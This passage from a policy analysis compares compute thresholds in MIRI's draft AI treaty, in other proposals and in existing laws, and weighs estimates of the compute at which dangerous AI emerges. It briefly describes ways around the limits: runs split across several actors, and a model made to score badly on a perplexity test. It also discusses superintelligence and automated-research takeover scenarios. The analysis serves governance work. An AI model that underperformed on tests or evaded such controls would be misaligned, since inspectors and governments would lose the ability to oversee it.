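How restrictive the 10^23 FLOP limit is depends on what the developer wants to do. Erben and colleagues calculate that AllenAI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, one two-hundredth of the limit, to tune its Tülu 405B model to give answers that people prefer. They estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3 405B on example answers, although this relies on a guess about how much text Meta used at each step. The fifth of R1's computing that went into teaching it to reason comes to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit, so nobody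 could lawfully repeat the step from V3 to R1 in the same way.

But developers can do a lot of reinforcement learning with 10^23 FLOP if the model takes little compute to run. Generating a token and learning from it takes 8 FLOP per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, could train on about 960 billion tokens within the limit, or 96 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. That is enough for serious training in a particular skill. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute.

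General ability is harder to raise than a specific skill. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that a developer has to add about 14% of a model's original training compute before its loss improves by a clearly detectable amount. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is only 3% of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, and 0.1% of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. So the limit should keep old models from getting much better in general, while still allowing someone to make one considerably better at a specific task, such as finding flaws in software.

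Other rules for further training use a percentage. Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning below 15% of the original compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A percentage makes sense for deciding who has to do the paperwork, but in a ban it would give the largest allowance to the most powerful models, a problem MIRI's fixed number avoids. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than thirty times the strict threshold for new models.

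A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to each post-training run, and the draft doesn't say that successive runs add up. Inspectors would notice a company that asked for approval of ten runs at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, but not ten hobbyists who passed a downloaded model along, each training it for a week on 16 H100s and staying just below the monitored threshold. Together the hobbyists could add almost 10^23 FLOP without telling anyone, and others could then continue. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up the compute from all the runs, and the agreement should do the same, though this would be difficult to enforce for public models.

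### Longer reasoning after training

A finished model can do better on a hard question if it uses more compute to answer it. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce hundreds of answers from which software picks the best. Running a finished model, called inference, doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't count as training under the MIRI definition.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, performance mostly levels off. The exceptions are mathematics and programming, probably because software can check many candidate answers in these fields. In these two fields, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. By these estimates, a model trained with 10^24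 FLOP could, with extra inference compute, perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP on many tasks and like one trained with at least 10^27 FLOP on some mathematical problems.

Using much more compute to answer a single question costs little. A 91-billion-parameter model, the size that can be trained with 10^24 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, uses about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Using a thousand times as much would take an H100 three minutes at full speed and cost about 15 cents at November 2026 prices. A million times as much would cost about $150. Real costs would be a few times higher because chips rarely run at full speed. Spending this much per question is too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but a government or company could afford it for one important problem.

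These exchange rates are rough. They come from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and a colleague, published before companies began training models specifically to reason at length, and some of the supporting data comes from simply sampling many answers. Newer models probably make better use of extra thinking. V4-Flash's strong results with a large thinking budget are consistent with this, but the model also benefits from better training methods, so its results don't show how much of the gain comes from inference.

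Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a thousand times the normal amount of inference would then count as a 10^26 model. This could work for a company that offers its model only through its own website. It would not work for a ban on training, because inspectors have to decide before the run starts, when they cannot know how much inference the model will later be run with. Anyone who downloaded a lawful model could also put it over the limit by running it with more inference.

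Aguirre would instead cap an AI's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100s. That would limit how much work an AI can do in a day, but an AI running at the cap could finish the three-minute answer in about two thousandths of a second, so the cap hardly affects how long a model can reason about a single problem.

Scher and colleagues set no limit on inference. They accept that their plan relies on AI progress continuing to need large amounts of training compute, and name OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that this may be changing. In November 2025 they thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it less likely to work.

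## The levels that other treaty proposals and laws have chosen

MIRI's limits are lower than most others. Other plans for an international agreement ban training starting at thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the laws that use compute thresholds don't ban any training. Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of a limit. Some drafters want to keep new models well below today's best, and others would allow models slightly better than those, while legislators have mostly wanted to know what the largest companies are doing.

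### Treaty proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared do not specify a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed a partly different set and found that drafters of international agreements generally want lower thresholds than legislators do.

The table below draws on both reviews and on the original texts of Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the essay by Aguirre, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. It also includes Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation and *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote in 2024 with Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The remaining rows are a licensing scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, the programme of the campaign group PauseAI, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah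 and colleagues.

| Proposal | Regulated from (FLOP) | Prohibited from (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Bilge's treaty, 2023 | 10^23 (joint international laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | 10^24 | none listed |
| PauseAI, 2024 | 10^25 | none listed |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 as an example | none of its own |
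| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 |

The proposals would treat a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose initial training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, very differently. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft would ban that run. Under Bilge's treaty, only the joint laboratory could carry it out, and under Trager's scheme, DeepSeek would need a licence. Aguirre's proposal would not require DeepSeek even to register the run.

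**Miotti's treaty** is the proposal most similar to the MIRI draft. Article II gives starting values for two thresholds, 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, though the abstract mentions only an agreed-upon threshold. Between the two, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and risk assessments. The lower threshold is so low that a single H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s would reach it in under twelve days, for about $820 at November 2026 prices.

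A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), explained the choice of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti argued that computers were reaching the processing power of the human brain, that GPT-4 already did better than most people on several professional and academic exams, and that some company leaders expected human-level AI within a few years. He added that better algorithms kept making models more powerful with the same compute, and that the vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10^24 FLOP.

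These arguments favor a low limit, but they support 10^23 about as well as 10^24, and someone slightly less worried could use them to justify 10^25. The 10^24 limit looks like a compromise between staying below GPT-4's training compute and leaving most of the industry unaffected.

Miotti's treaty also covers more than training. Governments would have to prohibit the possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP, including existing ones, so they would have had to withdraw GPT-4 from the public. MIRI avoids this problem by letting people keep their old models. However, Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, so on a literal reading a very large run might contain hardly any FLOP and escape the limit.

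***A Narrow Path*** sets a much higher limit than Miotti's earlier treaty, although he helped write both. Koopmanschap and Barten list its levels as 10^25 FLOP for licensing and 10^27 for prohibition, so the ban starts a thousand times higher than it did in 2023. This is probably partly because *A Narrow Path* depends less on the FLOP limit. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and according to Aguirre it relies on outright prohibitions of certain kinds of AI and would move all frontier development into a single international body.

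The plan also limits computing speed to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. If that limit applies to the hardware used for training, a run at top speed would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish within a year could use only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the speed limit would usually take effect first.

**Aguirre** chose 10^27 FLOP because it was larger than any training run up to March 2025, when he published his essay. He accepts that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a different number. He pairs each limit on total compute with a limit on speed. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, and could not exceed 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s. In both cases, hardware running at the speed limit would take about four months to reach the total, which is a plausible length for a big training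 run.

A cap this high is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that it would stop human-level AI from causing serious harm, since a compute limit would have to be quite low to do that. He proposes licensing such systems and holding their developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even when they were not careless. The liability would apply to AI that is at once highly capable, general and able to act on its own. Developers could avoid it by staying below a tenth of each cap, which for training is 10^26 FLOP.

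Twenty-one months later, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still half of Aguirre's cap. If governments had adopted 10^27 in March 2025, they would not have stopped any known run since then, at least by the usual way of counting compute, which is narrower than Aguirre's. Models have improved a great deal in that time, so a cap just above the largest existing run does little to freeze capability near the frontier, even if it stays in force and everyone obeys it.

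**Al Ramiah and colleagues** describe the mechanisms for a pause in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* but don't commit to a compute threshold. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten later list 10^25 FLOP as the paper's prohibited level. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the listing may reflect what the team had in mind, but the earlier paper doesn't propose a ban at that level.

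The paper is more specific about how to change a threshold. A panel of experts would track a broad set of capability tests, and when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel could adjust the limit. Changes to the limit would then be based on evidence, but the panel would need another reason for choosing the starting level.

### Exemptions for an international laboratory

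Some of the proposals let one institution exceed the limit. Bilge's treaty limits private companies to 10^23 FLOP, lets a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train up to 2.5 × 10^25, and bans anything larger. Miotti would let a Multinational AGI Consortium train models above 10^24 FLOP, in a closed facility with an isolated network, to learn how to control them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.

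With such an exemption, the threshold determines who may build powerful AI, and the exempt laboratory could still build a dangerous model. Supporters accept this because they think safety research needs powerful models to study, and because a single project has no rival to race against. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with no such exemption, which would require audits above a compute threshold and let government AI safety institutes have a model's development paused if the risk is unacceptable. They leave the choice of threshold to those institutes and call finding the right level a research priority.

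### Legal thresholds

Existing laws set higher compute thresholds and impose much weaker requirements. The table lists the main laws and two past American measures.

| Measure | Level (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as an indication | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, incident reports, precautions | In force |
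| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety information, incident reports | Signed in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed in 2024 |

The European Union's main level is 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that level, so when the EU negotiated the Act in 2023, it aimed at only the most advanced models. The European Commission's guidelines use a lower level, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that can generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. The duties at that level are mostly paperwork.

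Aguirre points out that the Act exempts military AI and does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. A company could therefore legally train a model with 10^28 FLOP in Europe, as long as it notified the Commission and met the Act's other duties.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 FLOP.

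If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, much of frontier development now falls below the American threshold. The effect is limited under the California law, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. But it is a reason for caution about using 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier.

The level of 10^26 started with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report on training runs above that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would initially have covered models above the same level, but the governor vetoed it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) records.

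The legislators behind all these American and European schemes expected the threshold to go out of date. The Biden order let the Secretary of Commerce revise it, SB 1047 gave the job to a state agency, and the European Commission can change the EU's level without a full vote in parliament. Miotti's treaty would also have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

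Frequent revision is fairly easy when a threshold only determines which companies must file paperwork with a regulator. It is much harder when the United States and China have to agree, and when lowering the threshold makes a planned product illegal. A treaty whose limit needs to fall every year would have to settle in advance who can lower it and on what evidence. Otherwise, review conferences after the first could achieve nothing.

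### Whether 10^24 is politically possible

MIRI's strict threshold is a tenth of the EU's main level and a hundredth of California's. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised this gap under MIRI's explanation of its numbers. The commenter supported the proposal but expected officials to answer that current rules don't count models trained with so little compute as frontier models, which would put the plan outside the range of policies politicians are willing to discuss.

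The same commenter saw a possible way round this. Governments were already retreating from their own rules, with the EU simplifying its digital laws and the Trump administration attacking state laws such as SB 53. People might conclude that regulators did not know what they were doing and that a stricter halt was needed while they worked it out. The commenter also thought legislators had based their thresholds on political feasibility rather than safety analysis. MIRI agreed that its work could help here, since it had "focused largely on the safety analysis part", and hoped current regulators would find the reasoning useful too.

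The comparison with existing law is somewhat misleading because the thresholds serve different purposes. A legislator who wants incident reports from the richest companies has no reason to go down to 10^24 FLOP, and choosing 10^25 or 10^26 doesn't imply that everything below is safe. European law already covers models at 10^23 FLOP when the duty is light enough. The ban is unprecedented, as is, to a lesser extent, the requirement that foreign inspectors approve each run from 10^22 FLOP.

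But MIRI's reply doesn't solve the political problem. Governments can use safety analysis to find a limit that would protect them, but it will only do so if they agree to it. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would require almost no company to change its plans today. A ban at 10^24 would cost every leading developer its next general-purpose model, and those companies have the money and lobbyists to oppose it.

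Still, raising the threshold would probably win over fewer governments than one might hope. A government that sees no serious risk of extinction has little reason to accept a ban with inspections at any level. One that does see the risk will want a limit low enough to prevent it, and will find 10^27 hard to justify if superintelligence might take only 10^26. So the main political task is to persuade governments of the danger. The exact level matters more in the final bargaining, when half-persuaded governments weigh what they would give up.

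No government appears to have endorsed an international FLOP limit, and the closest steps governments have taken are much vaguer. France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the call contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. "The AI arms race has a new front" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

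### Limits on something other than FLOP

A few proposals add other measures to the FLOP count or replace it. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI would also consider the number of parameters and whether people expect a model to exceed GPT-4. PauseAI admits that such expectations are hard to form and that this part of its threshold may be hard to enforce. Others have suggested the quality of the training data or the design of the model, but Heim and Koessler object that there is no standard way to measure data quality and that design is hard to express as a number. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose limits at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of numbers. Those limits describe the goal, but inspectors would still need a way to tell whether a planned run exceeds them.

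The most prominent rival to FLOP in late 2026 came from OpenAI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which is the loss expressed on a different scale, as the measure. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

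A perplexity limit is attractive for a treaty because perplexity measures the result of training. Better training methods let developers build a stronger model within the same FLOP limit, but they don't change the quality of prediction that a perplexity limit permits. Loss is also fairly predictable, so developers would have some idea beforehand whether a model would exceed the limit.

Anthropic's Kaplan replied within days. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. His comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss, supports the first and third points. A developer held to a perplexity limit could stop initial training just short of the limit and use the rest of its chips for reinforcement learning.

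Gaming a perplexity test would be a bigger problem between governments than between companies. A developer could make a model look weaker than it is by making it predict the test text badly, which might be done by leaving similar text out of the training data or adjusting the model before the test. Inspectors would have to work out whether a poor score was genuine. A developer hiding FLOP, by contrast, has to hide chips and electricity use, or falsify records that inspectors can compare with both. Perplexity could still be useful alongside a FLOP limit, for example as one of the tests inspectors run on models in the monitored band.

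## The safety margin below dangerous capability

Whichever measure negotiators use, they have to choose a safety margin, which is the compute at which they expect dangerous capability to appear divided by the compute they permit. If models become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 leaves a margin of 1,000. Nobody knows whether 10^27 is even roughly the right figure.

### Why MIRI sets the limit below the frontier

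For legal purposes, Scher and colleagues define ASI as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also want to stop development before an AI can automate AI research, because such an AI could quickly produce better ones. There are therefore two dangerous capability levels, and AI would probably reach the one for automated research first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says the world should have the most advanced AI it can without adding much catastrophic risk. A limit that is too low wastes a great deal of value, but governments can raise it later. If the limit is too high and someone trains an artificial superintelligence, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

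Comparing the safety margin to braking before an unseen cliff assumes that the cliff exists. A government that thinks further training will probably not lead to disaster, or that the danger is very far off, will want a smaller margin. Restricting training also has greater downsides than a driver arriving late. But the case for a margin requires only a serious chance of an irreversible disaster and no reliable warning before it.

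### What scaling laws leave open

Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, so they can't identify the dangerous level of compute unless researchers connect loss to what the model can do in the world. Researchers can check how well loss tracks benchmark scores, but they must then show that the benchmark resembles real work, which is notoriously hard. A curve fitted to 2022 methods and data also shows only the compute required with those methods, and developers have since found better ones.

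Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to get from loss to ability with a single assumption: if a judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between a model's loss and that minimum shows how much evidence each token gives, on average, that a machine wrote it. From their equations, the number of tokens a judge must read to be 90% sure is roughly

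k ≈ 1.8 × s / d

where k is the number of tokens, d is the gap in loss, and s is how many times slower a human judge is than a perfect one. The 1.8 is the average amount of evidence a perfect judge needs, in the same units as the loss.

The rest of the estimate depends on guesses about k and s. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses the same method to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its test is whether an AI can imitate a scientific paper. In a poll, Epoch AI's staff estimated k at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000, and s at about 53. These midpoints give a d of about 0.0044, which implies a training run of about 10^35 FLOP under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law.

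That figure is extremely sensitive to the guesses. Compute in the scaling law rises with about the 6.5th power of k, so a text ten times longer takes about three million times the compute. The polled range for k alone changes the answer by a factor of 10^13. Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, since a model might do good research without being able to pass for a human researcher. It therefore adjusts the figures downwards, which turns 10^35 into about 10^32.

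### The two bets

Without a reliable estimate, the MIRI draft relies on two bets:

1. The methods and data that exist when the agreement begins cannot produce ASI with 10^24 FLOP.
2. Methods that people discover illegally afterwards cannot produce ASI with 10^22 FLOP.

The second number is lower because inspectors check the code of every declared run above it.

The safety of the second bet depends on how much compute existing methods need to produce ASI. If the first bet barely holds and they need slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, an illegal method would have to be about 100 times more efficient to produce ASI with 10^22 FLOP. If existing methods need 10^27 FLOP, the illegal one would have to be 100,000 times more efficient. The second bet therefore looks safer than the first against small improvements, but riskier if somebody finds an entirely different way to build AI.

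The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models also assumes that this much training cannot make the best existing model unacceptably dangerous, a bet MIRI does not list. That much training is enough to improve a particular skill considerably, and AI research may be such a skill. This seems to be the riskiest of the three bets by late 2026, because developers would be starting from much stronger models.

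### Estimates based on the human brain

The best-known estimates of the dangerous level start from biology. Miotti's 2023 case for a limit of 10^24 FLOP drew on a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that pointed to human-level AI in the 2020s. Moravec compared the processing power of computers with that of the brain, which gives a speed of computation rather than the total amount that a training limit would cap.

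The estimates of total compute in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) are now mostly of historical interest, but later models still borrow from them. Cotra assumed that a brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, which happens to equal MIRI's strict threshold.

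Cotra doubted that a machine would learn so efficiently. GPT-3 had already trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text without becoming transformative, so she put the median for this "lifetime anchor" a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. She gave more weight to anchors that scaled up the neural networks of 2020 to about ten times the brain's computing speed. For these, the estimate depended mainly on how long a model has to act before it gets feedback. Training takes fairly little compute if feedback comes within seconds or minutes, but each lesson takes far more if feedback comes only after years.

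| Anchor | Compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime | about 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network with ten times the brain's computing speed, short to long feedback times | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
| All animal brains in evolutionary history | about 10^41 | 10% |

She gave another 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome, and the last 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

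All these figures assume 2020 methods. If the compute needed for a given ability has since fallen by a factor of three each year, it has fallen about 700-fold in six years. That would lower the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just above MIRI's strict threshold, and the lowest neural-network estimate to about 10^28 FLOP. Cotra warned that better algorithms could eventually push the requirement below 10^23 FLOP.

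*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) criticises the approach for resting on one narrow estimate of the brain's computing speed, roughly one operation each time a synapse fires. In the neural-network anchors, a larger model also needs more data, so a hundredfold error in the brain's speed changes the estimated training compute by a factor of about 10,000. The error could be in either direction, and the criticism gives no reason to expect the true requirement to be higher rather than lower.

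Some later work still uses high estimates. A LessWrong discussion of forecasting, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, includes a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, takes its central figure of about 3 × 10^36 FLOP from Cotra, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. If that range were right, even a limit of 10^27 FLOP would be at least a million times lower than necessary.

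There are good reasons not to rely on this safety margin. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that Cotra's forecast was roughly right about spending and hardware but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. With corrected rates, a later version of her model predicts human-level AI around 2030 instead of the 2040s. The article also warns against taking reassurance from a forecast's uncertainty, because the truth may as easily be worse than the forecast as better.

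### Estimates from the tasks AI can do

Newer forecasts mostly start from what AI systems have already done. METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents' time horizons, or how long a task can be, in human working time, before the agents usually fail. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses these time horizons to estimate the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) needed for an "Automated Coder".

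*Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved the forecast slightly earlier again. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is about a later milestone, the automation of nearly all AI research and development.

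A treaty needs a limit in FLOP, so negotiators would have to convert the dates these forecasts give. To do that, they would need to know how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. METR names both as main uncertainties in its model.

### The case that very little compute could be enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the dangerous level is far lower than any of these estimates. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become ASI, however large they get. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex. Such an algorithm already exists in the brain and is simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the brain's computation as a good upper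 bound on what a human-level machine needs.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Prominent models of that period took roughly 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, so his figure is between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. He also thinks going from the first impressive results to ASI might take no more than 30 person-years of research.

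Byrnes argues that simple ideas can be hard to discover, so such a valuable algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet. Causal inference, one of his examples, confused researchers for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others set out a simple framework for it. Byrnes expects language models to be at most a helpful research tool in finding the algorithm, but his argument would hardly change if they found it by themselves.

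If Byrnes is right, a lower training limit would hardly help, because tens of thousands of people would have enough hardware to build ASI, and a limit that exempts home computers would not stop them. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would fail if a rival approach needed far less compute, which is one reason they want to restrict research. Byrnes thinks regulators have almost no chance of controlling researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt compute limits in general, and is little help in choosing between 10^22 and 10^24.

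### Weighing the danger against the cost

Negotiators can still reason about a level they don't know. It is worth lowering the limit by another step as long as

q × ΔP × L > ΔV

Here ΔP is the fall in the probability that the dangerous level lies below the limit, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and ΔV is the value of the harmless training that the lower limit would prevent. q is the chance that permitting training at a dangerous level ends in catastrophe, which would require somebody to train the model and then fail to control it. The best limit is the one at which the two sides are equal.

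Suppose, purely for illustration, that the base-10 logarithm of the dangerous level follows a normal distribution with a mean of 27, so that the danger is equally likely to start above or below 10^27 FLOP. If the standard deviation is 1.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true level is within a factor of 30 of 10^27 FLOP. If the standard deviation is 3, there is the same chance that it is within a factor of 1,000.

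| Limit (FLOP) | Chance that danger lies below it, standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 10^24 | 2% | 16% |
| 10^26 | 25% | 37% |

Lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 reduces the risk by 23 percentage points in the first case and 21 in the second. Lowering it further to 10^22 reduces the risk by about 2 more points in the first case but 11 in the second. Two people with the same best guess can therefore favor different limits if one is less certain, and that person should want the lower limit.

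To compare this with the cost, suppose q is 10% and a catastrophe would cost a hundred years of world output. Lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 would then be worth a little over two years of world output with either standard deviation. Lowering it again to 10^22 would be worth just over a year of output with the larger standard deviation and less than three months with the smaller one. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations would put L much higher and choose an even lower limit.

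The assumed mean matters at least as much as the spread. With a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, the chance that the danger lies below 10^24 falls from 16% to 2%. If Byrnes has a 10% chance of being right, most of that probability lies below 10^22, where neither limit would remove the risk. The formula cannot supply these probabilities, but governments can use it to see which of their disagreements affect the limit.

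### The objection that nothing has gone wrong so far

The illustration doesn't account for the fact that people have used Grok 4 since 2025 without a catastrophe. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it gives a 42% chance that the dangerous level is below 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4's estimated training compute.

One reader of the MIRI draft argued that the agreement should allow any training run weaker than the largest existing ones. The reader calculated that the 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities would need about 2,000 years to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP at half speed. Even with methods ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years, so the reader suggested allowing 64. Someone replying on the draft's side attributed most of the disagreement to the reader starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, when the draft's limit is 10^24. They referred the reader to MIRI's reasons for that limit and added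 that 8-bit arithmetic would double the chips' speed.

Forecasters have treated the absence of transformative AI as evidence about how much training compute it requires. Cotra ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind had used for its game-playing program AlphaStar, because companies would already have built transformative AI if that little compute were enough. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher levels. Barnett and Besiroglu made a similar adjustment for runs of about 10^25 FLOP.

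Existing training runs are evidence only about the methods their developers used, so they don't show that every level below 5 × 10^26 FLOP is safe or that a limit of 10^24 is needlessly low. If efficiency tripled each year, methods would become 500 times as efficient in less than six years, and a run at 10^24 FLOP would then match Grok 4's. Existing models may also have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet. MIRI points out that tests often miss some of a model's abilities, and developers can add more through further training or longer reasoning.

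For ASI, the objection is still fairly strong. Developers have trained many models with more than 10^24 FLOP and none of them is an ASI, so MIRI's first bet would probably prove correct if the agreement began today. The evidence on automated AI research is less reassuring. In late 2025, MIRI could cite anecdotes that AI was speeding up work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's plan for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder is mid-2028, only about a year and a half away.

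An Automated Coder could not do all of a researcher's job, because someone would still have to decide which experiments are worth running. In METR's model, nearly all AI research is automated only around 2032.

Even so, the dangerous level may not be far above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from that size, they will be only about ten times as big by mid-2028. A leading company might also reach dangerous capability with smaller runs, since most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

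An automated researcher would matter so much because a company could run a huge number of copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models use around 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so those chips could do as much work each day as about 20 million researchers. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million and assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models.

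The same arithmetic applies to small clusters. Suppose a 91-billion-parameter model, which a developer could lawfully train with 10^24 FLOP, were good enough to do AI research. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their top speed could generate about 760 million tokens a day, equal to the work of 1,500 researchers, and nobody would have to declare the chips. MIRI worries about AI research in particular because inspectors could hardly verify a ban on it if many people had such models.

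A limit near 5 × 10^26 therefore seems too high, since it might leave little margin below the compute needed to train an automated researcher. The absence of a catastrophe so far is a better argument for choosing 10^25 over 10^24 than for setting the limit that high. MIRI's case for 10^24 depends on how much methods will improve before and during the agreement.

### Preventing ASI or preventing any advance

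MIRI mainly wants to ensure that nobody trains an ASI or another unacceptably dangerous AI. Other supporters of a limit might want to stop new models from surpassing existing ones at all. For example, MIRI notes that even a small improvement could matter to someone who fears job losses.

If the aim is to prevent ASI, the right limit depends on how much training compute it would take to produce a dangerous model, and that limit could be higher than today's frontier. A government confident that permitted methods needed at least 10^29 FLOP to produce one could allow training runs of 10^27 FLOP and still have a 100-fold safety margin. New models could then be better than any available now.

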